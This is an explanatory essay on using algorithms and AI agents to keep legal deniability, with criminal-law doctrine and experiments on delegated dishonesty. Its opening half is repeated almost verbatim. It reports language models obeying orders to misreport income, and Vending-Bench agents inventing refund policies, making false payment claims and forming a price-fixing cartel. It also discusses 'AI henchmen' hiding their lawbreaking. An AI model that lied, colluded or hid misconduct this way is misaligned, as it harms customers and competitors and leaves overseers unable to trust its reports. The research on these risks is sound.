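# Delegating decisions to algorithms and AI agents as a way to keep deniability

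## Why not knowing can protect a principal

Firms and individuals let software make many choices that people used to make for them, such as what rent to ask, whom to interview, and how hard to chase an unpaid bill. Someone who delegates such a choice can gain from the resulting act without knowing its details. Under many legal rules, liability depends on what a person knew or intended, so not knowing can be worth money.

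Take a manager who runs an apartment building for a property company. Every morning a program shows her a rent for each vacant unit, she clicks to accept it, and in three years she has never asked how the program arrives at the figures. Suppose it works partly from confidential rents and occupancy rates that competing landlords supply. The company has earned more, the tenants have paid more, and the manager can truthfully say that she had no idea. (The lawsuits over RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, grew out of arrangements of roughly this kind.)

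The property company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whose benefit another person or a system acts. It is also the deployer, because it put the software to work, while the firm that built the software is the developer. The rent program only makes recommendations, whereas an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps. The company could tell an agent to fill the building at the best rents it can get, and leave the advertising, screening and haggling to it. Deniability is being able to say, credibly and with some protection from blame or liability, that one did not know or intend what happened. Even a true denial gives no protection under a rule that applies regardless of what the person knew, though a false denial can work for years if nobody can disprove it.

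### Three things a principal may not know

A principal may not know what the system did, what information it used, or why it chose that act over another. The manager knows what rent the program set, because it is on her screen. She does not know that rivals' confidential figures went into it, or why the program held a unit empty at $2,400 when it would have filled at $2,200. An owner who tells an AI agent to recover overdue rent, and then looks only at the bank balance, may not even know what the agent did. It may have sent polite reminders or threatened tenants with lawsuits that nobody meant to file.

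Which gap in a principal's knowledge matters depends on the legal rule. In a fraud case it is usually the false statement, in a price-fixing case often the source of the data, and in a case of intentional discrimination the reason for turning an applicant away. Reasons are the hardest of these to recover afterwards. A principal can often look up what the system did and what data it used, but may get no reliable answer when asking why. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, describes generative AI models as black boxes whose behaviour is largely unexplainable for now, and so hard to predict.

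All of this can happen inside a firm whose systems hold every detail. The vendor's database stores the competitors' figures, and the property company's own server keeps a copy of each recommendation. The technician who connected the two knows which fields go out each night but not what they are for. The executive who signed the contract remembers a slide that promised higher revenue. Anyone with the right passwords could put the pieces together in an afternoon, and nobody has a reason to. Large organisations had this problem long before machine learning, but *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021), an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that algorithmic decisions will make it harder still to trace corporate misconduct to one offending person. (Whether a court may add up the fragments and treat the company as knowing the total is a separate dispute.)

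### How legal rules make ignorance valuable

Criminal law shows the value of ignorance most clearly. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted and many US states have drawn on, requires a mental element for each material part of an ordinary offence. Depending on the offence, that element is purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If a state made it a crime to set rents with competitors' confidential data, the manager's guilt would then depend on her state of mind.

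- She acts purposely if she wanted rents based on such data and picked this program believing, or hoping, that it used them.
- She acts knowingly if the vendor's trainer told her where the data came from and she went on clicking.
- She acts recklessly if a colleague's warning made her aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and she consciously disregarded it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
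- She acts negligently if the thought never crossed her mind but should have, and her failure to see the risk was a gross departure from reasonable care.

Under the code, ignorance is a defence when it negates the state of mind that the offence requires. Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, but not the reverse. A manager who did not know the relevant facts will therefore defeat a charge that requires knowledge, but may still lose on one that requires only recklessness. Ignorance of the law does not help her, apart from narrow exceptions such as reliance on an official statement of the law. Her protection comes from not knowing the facts, and an algorithm that shows her only a number leaves her ignorant of them.

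How well ignorance protects a principal therefore depends largely on how often recklessness or a lesser mental state is enough for liability. Most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require at least knowledge, according to Just Security, and a person accused of helping or conspiring in someone else's crime must have intended that crime to succeed. Recklessness is not easy to prosecute either. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives had known of the design flaw and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

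By contrast, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and neighbours and professionals had repeatedly warned her. The California Supreme Court later held that the charge required only awareness of endangering another person's life. The warnings were the main evidence of her awareness, so a principal who wants deniability has a reason to avoid receiving any.

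The law largely deals with this by making companies answer for what people do on their behalf. Under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs. This liability is vicarious, meaning that the employer need not be at fault. For crimes, *Corporate Criminal Liability*, an article indexed by the US Office of Justice Programs, gives the conditions: the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, and a court can impute the employee's act and intent to the company. A company that has a clerk fix prices is therefore still liable. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* describes the doctrine as the anchor of federal corporate criminal law for more than a century and says it reaches virtually any crime.

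But *respondeat superior* needs someone whose wrong the court can attribute to the employer. If the manager knew nothing, she has no guilty knowledge to attribute, and the program is a poor substitute for her. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not "agents" in the common-law sense. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) points out that the doctrine can be applied to an AI agent only if the agent's own behaviour can be called a tort (a civil wrong). The doctrine also makes only the employer liable. The executive who asked for higher revenue and no details is not the clerk's employer, and can avoid liability even when the company pays.

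Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think existing law works better than this suggests, at least outside criminal law. They argue that contract and tort law already tend to make principals bear the risk of the discretion they delegate, so giving an AI agent a broad mandate should increase the deployer's exposure to liability. That seems right when the agent makes a bad bargain or misleads a customer. For crimes, they accept that there is a "responsibility gap". A trading system may arrive at market manipulation on its own, and the harm then fits the definition of an offence although no programmer, deployer or user intended it.

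### Looking away on purpose

If ignorance were always a defence, people would arrange to be ignorant. Courts have long used the doctrine of willful blindness to address this, and American lawyers now cite the U.S. Supreme Court's formulation of it in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

In this case, SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings and copied everything except its looks. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent in his search and wrote a reassuring letter. Pentalpha sold the fryers to Sunbeam, an American company, which undercut SEB. When SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam's infringement, Pentalpha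 replied that it had not known of any patent.

The court agreed that the claim required knowledge, and by eight votes to one it still upheld the verdict for SEB. A defendant is willfully blind, and a court may treat that as knowledge, if two things are true:

1. The defendant believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

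Together, the two parts set a stricter standard than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of it but did not. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, and the justices rejected that standard because it required neither a strong enough belief nor an active effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha lost because of its own actions, which included keeping the lawyer uninformed. The justices could see no motive for doing so "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

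Apply this to the apartment manager and the result is uncomfortable. If she never wondered about the rents, she fails the first part of the test and keeps her defence. If she strongly suspected the truth and simply went on clicking, she meets the first part, but it is doubtful that silence counts as a deliberate action. She is in real danger if she told the vendor to leave the methodology out of its reports, or walked out of the training session when the data sources came up. The *Model Penal Code* is harder on her in one respect. Its definition of knowledge covers anyone aware of a high probability that a fact exists, with no need for evasive steps, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. (How either test fits a system that nobody has examined is a harder question.)

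Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. Someone can see a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none. He was also unsure whether the two are equally blameworthy, and asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the perjury. He added that the facts that show willful blindness are often strong evidence of actual knowledge, so a jury that hears about the uninformed lawyer may well decide that Pentalpha knew.

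### A human subordinate compared with software

People have long used subordinates as a buffer. O'Keefe et al. note that middle managers sometimes break the law to hit targets and hide it from senior management. Software may lack several ordinary features of human employees that are inconvenient for a principal who wants to know nothing.

A human agent can refuse instructions, owes obedience only to lawful ones, and stays personally liable for unlawful acts committed on orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) makes a similar point about ethics, that people often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal commands. In an experiment reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), many human agents refused fully dishonest instructions even though they would have earned money by following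 them, while four language models, since superseded, complied 79% to 98% of the time.

Developers can design AI systems to refuse instructions. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power has always needed, and to refuse as an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law. But each developer decides whether its system will refuse, and O'Keefe et al. expect a healthy demand for what they call AI henchmen, loyal agents that break the law whenever doing so serves the principal.

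A human employee who feels uneasy can also demand a clear order. "Do you want me to call the other landlords?" is an awkward question for the boss, who will know what is going on whatever the answer. The employee has good reason to ask, and to want the answer in writing, because the employee may be prosecuted. An AI agent doesn't face that risk. It can stop and ask for confirmation if it is designed to, but a deployer who dislikes the questions may be able to switch them off.

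Human accomplices may also testify against a principal in the hope of a lighter sentence, an incentive that software does not have. In the prosecution of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, the chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and gave evidence against their colleagues, three of whom were convicted at trial. O'Keefe et al. add that an AI henchman might have erasable memory, and might hide its lawbreaking even from its own principal, who could then sincerely deny knowing about it. This protection may be limited, since software can also leave far fuller records than a human accomplice does, if nobody deletes them.

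## Why not knowing can protect a principal

Firms and individuals now let software make many choices that other people used to make for them, such as what rent to ask, whom to interview, and how hard to chase an unpaid bill. Someone who delegates such a choice can gain from the resulting act without knowing its details. Under many legal rules, liability depends on what a person knew or intended, so not knowing can save them money.

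Take a manager who runs an apartment building for a property company. Every morning a program shows her a rent for each vacant unit, she clicks to accept it, and in three years she has never asked how the program arrives at the figures. Suppose it works partly from confidential rents and occupancy rates that competing landlords supply. The company has earned more, the tenants have paid more, and the manager can truthfully say that she had no idea. (The lawsuits over RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, grew out of arrangements of roughly this kind.)

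The property company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whose benefit another person or a system acts. It is also the deployer, because it put the software to work, while the firm that built the software is the developer. The rent program only makes recommendations, whereas an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps. The company could tell an agent to fill the building at the best rents it can get, and leave the advertising, screening and negotiating to it. Deniability is being able to say, credibly and with some protection from blame or liability, that one did not know or intend what happened. A credible denial does not always protect the company, because some rules apply regardless of what it knew, even if the denial is true. Where knowledge does matter, a false denial can work for years if nobody can disprove it.

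### Three things a principal may not know

A principal may not know what the system did, what information it used, or why it chose that act over another. A property manager who uses a pricing program can see the rent it sets, but she may not know that rivals' confidential figures went into it, or why the program left a unit empty at $2,400 when it would have filled at $2,200. An owner who tells an AI agent to recover overdue rent and then checks only the bank balance may not even know what the agent did. It may have sent polite reminders, or it may have threatened tenants with lawsuits that nobody meant to file.

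Which gap in the principal's knowledge matters depends on the legal rule. In a fraud case the gap usually concerns the false statement itself, in a price-fixing case often the source of the data, and in a case of intentional discrimination the reason for turning an applicant away. Reasons are the hardest of these to recover afterwards. A principal can often look up what the system did and what data it used, but may ask why and get no reliable answer. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers on criminal liability, describes generative AI models as black boxes whose behaviour is largely unexplainable for now, and so hard to predict.

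All of this can happen inside a firm whose systems hold every detail. The vendor's database stores the competitors' figures, and the property company's own server keeps a copy of each recommendation. The technician who connected the two knows which fields go out each night but not what they are for. The executive who signed the contract remembers a slide that promised higher revenue. Anyone with the right passwords could put the pieces together in an afternoon, and nobody has a reason to. Large organisations had this problem long before machine learning, but *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021), an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that algorithmic decisions will make it harder still to trace corporate misconduct to one offending person. (Whether a court may add up the fragments and treat the company as knowing the total is a separate dispute.)

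### How legal rules make ignorance valuable

The value of ignorance is clearest in criminal law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted and many US states have drawn on, a person is guilty of an ordinary offence only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the offence requires, with respect to each material part of it. If a state made it a crime to set rents with competitors' confidential data, the manager's guilt would depend partly on her state of mind.

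- She acts purposely if she wanted rents based on such data and picked this program believing, or hoping, that it used them.
- She acts knowingly if the vendor's trainer told her where the data came from and she went on clicking.
- She acts recklessly if a colleague's warning made her aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and she consciously disregarded it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
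- She acts negligently if the thought never crossed her mind but should have, and her failure to see the risk was a gross departure from reasonable care.

Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, but not the reverse. Ignorance is a defence under the code when it negates the state of mind that the offence requires. So a manager who did not know will defeat a charge that requires knowledge, but may still lose on one that requires only recklessness. Ignorance of the law is no defence, apart from narrow exceptions such as reliance on an official statement of the law. A manager who sees only a number on a screen remains ignorant of the facts behind it, and that kind of ignorance can protect her.

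How much a principal gains from not knowing therefore depends on how often the law requires only recklessness or less. Most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require at least knowledge, according to Just Security, and a person accused of helping or conspiring in someone else's crime must have intended that crime to succeed. Recklessness is also hard to prosecute. After a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that executives had known of the design flaw and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been paying attention to a streaming device.

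A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and neighbours and professionals had repeatedly warned her. The California Supreme Court later held that the charge required only awareness of endangering another person's life. Knoller could hardly deny that awareness after so many warnings. A principal who wants to keep deniability therefore has a reason to avoid receiving warnings.

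The law largely deals with this by making companies answer for what people do on their behalf. Under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs. This liability is vicarious, meaning the employer need not be at fault. *Corporate Criminal Liability*, an article in the library of the US Office of Justice Programs, says a company is liable for a crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, and a court can impute the employee's act and intent to the company. A company therefore cannot avoid liability for price-fixing by having a clerk do it. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* says the doctrine has been the basis of federal corporate criminal law for more than a century and applies to virtually any crime.

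But *respondeat superior* requires someone whose wrong the court can attribute to the employer. If the manager knew nothing, there is no guilty knowledge to attribute, and the program cannot easily take her place. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not "agents" in the common-law sense. O'Keefe et al. (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that applying the doctrine to an AI agent requires treating the agent's own behaviour as a tort, or civil wrong. The doctrine also makes only the employer liable. The executive who asked for higher revenue and no details is not the clerk's employer, and can avoid liability even when the company pays.

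Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think existing law copes better than this suggests, at least outside criminal law. They argue that contract and tort law already tend to place the risk of delegated discretion on the principal, so giving an AI agent a broad mandate should increase the deployer's exposure to liability. That seems right for a bad bargain or a misleading statement to a customer. But they accept that criminal law has a "responsibility gap". A trading system may arrive at market manipulation by itself, and the harm then fits the definition of an offence even though no programmer, deployer or user intended it.

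### Looking away on purpose

If ignorance were always a defence, people would arrange to be ignorant. Courts have long addressed this with the doctrine of willful blindness, which the U.S. Supreme Court reduced to a two-part test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong with no US patent markings and copied everything except its looks. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, without telling him the design was a copy. The lawyer searched, missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. Pentalpha sold the fryers to Sunbeam, an American company, which undercut SEB. When SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing infringement, Pentalpha replied that it had not known of the patent until it heard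 about SEB's suit against Sunbeam.

The court agreed that the claim required knowledge, and by eight votes to one it still upheld the judgment for SEB. A defendant is willfully blind, and a court may treat that as knowledge, if two things are true:

1. The defendant believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

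The two-part test is stricter than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of it but did not. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the justices rejected that standard because it required too little belief and no active effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost because of its own actions, which included keeping its lawyer uninformed. The justices could see no motive for that "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

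Apply this to the apartment manager and the result is uncomfortable. If she never wondered about the rents, she falls outside the first part of the test and keeps her defence. If she strongly suspected the truth and simply went on clicking, she meets the first part, but it is doubtful that silence counts as a deliberate action. She is in real danger if she told the vendor to leave the methodology out of its reports, or walked out of the training session when the data sources came up. The *Model Penal Code* is harder on her in one respect. Its definition of knowledge covers anyone aware of a high probability that a fact exists, with no need for evasive steps, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. (How either test fits an automated system that nobody has examined is a harder question.)

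Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. Someone can see a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none. He also doubted that the two are equally blameworthy, and asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the perjury. He added that the facts that show willful blindness are often strong evidence of actual knowledge. A jury that hears about Pentalpha's uninformed lawyer may well decide that the company knew.

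### A human subordinate compared with software

People have long used subordinates as a buffer. O'Keefe et al. note that middle managers sometimes break the law to hit targets and hide it from senior management. Software, though, may lack several ordinary features of human employees that are inconvenient for a principal who would prefer not to know.

Human agents can refuse unlawful instructions. They have a duty to obey only lawful ones, and they stay personally liable for unlawful acts they commit on orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) makes a similar point about ethics, that people often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal commands. In an experiment reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), many human agents refused fully dishonest instructions, even though they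 would have earned money by following them. Four language models, since superseded, complied with such instructions 79% to 98% of the time.

Developers can build AI systems to refuse. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate grabs for power have always needed, and to refuse to help, as an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law. Whether a given system refuses is largely up to its developer, and O'Keefe et al. expect considerable demand for what they call AI henchmen, loyal agents that break the law whenever it serves the principal.

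A human employee who feels uneasy can also demand a clear order. The boss cannot answer a question like "Do you want me to call the other landlords?" and remain ignorant. The employee has good reason to ask, and to want the answer in writing, because the employee may be put on trial. An AI agent does not face that risk. It will ask for confirmation if someone has designed it to, but a deployer who dislikes the questions may be able to switch them off.

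A human accomplice may also testify against the principal. In the prosecution of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, the chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues, and the government won convictions against three other officers. Prosecutors can't offer software a lighter sentence in exchange for testimony. O'Keefe et al. add that an AI henchman might have erasable memory, and might hide its lawbreaking even from its principal, who could then sincerely deny knowing about it. This advantage is easy to overrate, since software can also leave far fuller records than a human accomplice.

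The last difference is punishment, which can work for or against the principal. Fear of prison gives an employee a personal reason to hold back. Gervais and Nay argue that nobody can blame or sanction an AI system in a morally meaningful way, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that threats of sanctions would deter AI agents at all, because their motivations may differ so much from those of people and companies. So the principal no longer has to deal with a subordinate who fears punishment, but also loses a scapegoat. In Tempe, prosecutors could charge the human in the car, and where there is no such person they have more reason to look at the deployer.

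### When delegation pays

In an example with invented figures, a company is considering a pricing practice that would cost it $10 million if a court held it liable. If its own manager designs the practice, there is a 40% chance of detection and, if it is detected, a 50% chance that the other side can prove the mental element. The expected sanction is 0.4 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $2 million. If the company leaves pricing to software and asks no questions, the chance of detection stays at 40% but the chance of proof falls to 20%, which reduces the expected sanction to $0.8 million.

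That is a saving of $1.2 million. Against it stands the value of the control that the company gives up, because the software will make some mistakes that the manager would have caught. Put that at $0.5 million, and delegation pays by $0.7 million. In general it pays when

*d* × (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *S* > *C*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the chances of proving the mental element without and with delegation, *S* is the sanction, and *C* is the value of the lost control.

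The result is sensitive to *q*₁. If stored messages and logs bring the chance of proof back up to 45%, the saving shrinks to $0.2 million and the company is better off keeping control. If the legal rule has no mental element, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal and not knowing saves the company nothing. The formula also assumes that delegating doesn't change the chance of detection. This may understate the company's risk, because a program that does the same thing in a thousand buildings may be easier to notice than one manager in one building.

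This is the reasoning of the "bad man" in Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*, who cares about the law only for its material consequences, and O'Keefe et al. expect an AI henchman to reason the same way for its principal. Many deployers never make this calculation. Many firms buy pricing software because they expect it to price better than their managers do. For them *C* is negative, and they would delegate even if it did not change their legal risk. Such a firm's purchase order looks the same as that of a firm that set out to know nothing, and it can end up with the same protection.

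## Giving a machine a goal instead of an instruction

Suppose the owner who wants to recover overdue rent writes the collection rules herself. She then has to decide what happens on the tenth day, and a rule that reads "threaten a lawsuit we will not file" is an order to lie in her own words. She could instead tell an AI agent to recover 95% of the arrears by the end of the month, train a system on the letters of the former employee who collected the most, or write a prompt requesting only firmness and good results. The same threatening letter may go out in every case, but only in the first has she written an instruction to make the threat.

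The idea goes back to experiments with people. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between payoffs for themselves while the effect on another player stayed hidden. They could reveal it with one free click, but many did not and took the larger sum. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had participants choose agents to decide how much to give away. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) reports that those participants tended to choose the agents who would give least, and that donations fell. But the 2022 paper's own experiment found that people who delegated to artificial agents became more cooperative in a game about averting a shared loss, so delegation does not always make people behave worse.

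### Die rolls and a dial

The main evidence about machines comes from Köbis and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments in four main studies. In the basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling outside the laboratory.

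The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans to four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, each through a different interface. The second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. The shares of honest participants below cover both studies, but for the second they count only those who chose to delegate, apart from the group that had no program.

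| Condition | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Acting oneself | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Writing rules | Told the program which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Choosing training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | about 50% |
| Setting a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

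The program converted the chosen notch on the dial into a target total between 35 and 60. It then picked rolls at random and changed them until the sum matched the target. A participant who chose a middle notch had asked for more money, but no person had decided which rolls to misreport. The result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial as "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

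Making delegation voluntary changed little. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they got. Many of those given a vague interface still took advantage of its vagueness. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent by looking at its past reports instead of instructing it. They preferred dishonest agents, as Hamman's participants had preferred stingy ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

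### Asking in plain language

People now instruct most AI systems in ordinary words, so 390 participants in the third study wrote instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. Participants classified 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as in the rule-writing condition. The researchers found no reliable difference between instructions for people and those for machines.

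Some writers only hinted that they wanted the agent to cheat. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Outside raters saw a request for partial cheating in 25% of the instructions, while the writers put only 10% in that category. A hint can evidently be clear enough for a stranger to notice and still be deniable.

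The larger difference was that the language models obeyed orders to cheat far more often than human agents did. The fourth study repeated the comparison with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Principals intended machines to declare slightly less income than human agents (an average of 82.9% of the total, against 85.0%).

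When a principal wanted to hide all the income, 26% of human agents and 61% of machine agents followed the instruction fully and declared nothing, according to the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues. Humans and machines were equally likely to be fully honest, with 35% of each declaring every cent. Most of the remaining human agents hid part of the income, which only 4% of the machines did.

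The researchers also tested whether a warning would stop the four models from cheating. They tried a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a statement that misreporting this particular task is dishonest, and a flat prohibition. They put each warning either in the system instructions, which a deployer normally writes, or at the end of the user's prompt. In both tasks, the flat prohibition at the end of the prompt worked best. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it got, but the other three mostly kept cheating unless they got the flat prohibition at the end of the prompt.

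This is awkward for a deployer who wants to prevent misconduct, because she has to foresee and forbid each specific wrong. A deployer who would rather not know about misconduct has no reason to make that effort, and may have a reason not to, since prohibiting sham lawsuit threats would show that she had thought of them.

### Ignorance or a lighter conscience

Participants almost certainly knew that turning the dial towards profit would make the program misreport rolls, because anyone who understood the task could see that this was the only way to earn more than 35 cents. For the training data, Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common answers were correct. A participant who chose a middle setting on the dial did not know which rolls the program would change, but it is hard to think of a legal rule under which that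 would matter.

Köbis and colleagues suggest instead that people refrain from cheating partly because they do not want to look like cheats to themselves or others, and that a vague interface weakens this deterrent. This fits the overall pattern, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret the answers.

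Two other results don't fit the explanation well. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop that the researchers had not expected and that vagueness cannot explain. Plain-language instructions, which can be as vague as the writer likes, led to about as much cheating as explicit rules. Perhaps writing a sentence, even a vague one, feels more like asking for something than moving a dial does.

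Another problem is that only one of the dial's seven notches counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven, or 86% of the time, and the observed rate was 84% to 88%. This does not mean that people chose at random, and the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of the categories. But random settings would inflate those reports too, as would a habit of choosing something near the middle. The rule-writers had far more ways to cheat and mostly did not, so the number of dishonest options can't fully explain the result. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size may depend a good deal on the dial's design.

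The die-roll experiments did not let participants choose whether to learn what the system was about to do. A better test of chosen ignorance would offer them a free explanation, much as Dana, Weber and Kuang let participants reveal information with a free click, and count how many declined. A manager who declines an explanation of her hiring software because it might reveal discrimination is much closer to willful blindness than one who moves a dial whose effect she understands.

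So the dial would be a poor defence in court if the other side could prove what the participant understood. It protects the participant only by making that hard to prove. In the die-roll task it does even this poorly, because "maximize profit" could only mean "lie". A business has many honest ways to make more money, and nearly every firm gives its staff that goal. An owner who asks an agent to raise profits may sincerely not know that it will deceive anyone, and her instruction would look the same if she suspected it would. How much this protects her depends on how often agents with ordinary goals choose wrongful means.

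### Agents with ordinary business goals

The language models in those experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, has since run many newer models on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, agents, usually four of them, sell at the same location and can email one another. Each starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day.

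*Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes a study of 20 commercial AI models by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit but gave no instruction for or against cutting legal and ethical corners. Some refused refunds by describing defects as normal product variation, or cited company policies that did not exist. Three formed a price-fixing cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices.

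The change in how the agents handled refunds had an indirect cause. The agents also had to pay for the text they generated while reasoning, so time spent on a complaint cost them money. In their logs, they went from weighing each request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. An owner who made the same change in a real business would have adjusted a computing budget, and might not realize that this had affected refunds.

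Soltes says the agents' misconduct was deliberate, but a larger analysis makes that claim harder to generalize. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 models sent one another in 20 Arena simulations. They searched the archived instructions they could read and found none that encouraged or prohibited deception or collusion. They classified an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to coordinate prices or divide customers.

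By this definition 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every simulation produced some. Rerunning the analysis with classifiers from two other companies gave 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained a claim that the simulation's own records contradicted, and about 21% involved collusion. In one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to align prices at $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water. (An unanswered proposal counts here, so the figures do not show how often agents actually fixed prices.)

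Li and colleagues then looked for intent in the models' reasoning. Of the 218 misaligned emails with available reasoning, only 33 had a confirmed wrongful aim, mostly in cases of collusion. The main classifier found no such aim in any of the 131 cases of false factual claims. These counts are minimums because the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. The summaries also revealed knowing misrepresentation behind 69 emails that had looked innocent.

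Carelessness could explain many of the false claims. Agents sent only about a fifth of the emails containing a checkable claim right after checking any such claim. But all 137 false statements about payments concerned facts in the agent's own bank ledger, which the agent had read within the previous simulated day in 73% of cases. The agents were also coherent enough to act on what they wrote. They kept 57% of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in neutral ones.

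For the vending-machine owner, this means that an agent can send a supplier a false claim about a payment although she did not ask for it and nothing in the agent's recorded reasoning shows that it meant to lie. A rule that requires someone to have intended the falsehood then has little to work with. (Whether the law should count an agent's apparent aims as its deployer's is a separate question.)

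Conditions inside the business were also correlated with misaligned emails. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, and 1.65 times as high when the other agent had recently sent one. The link with low stock was weaker under the other two classifiers. If low stock does cause misaligned emails, an owner could make deception more likely by keeping her agent short of stock, without changing its instructions.

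### Which model and which target

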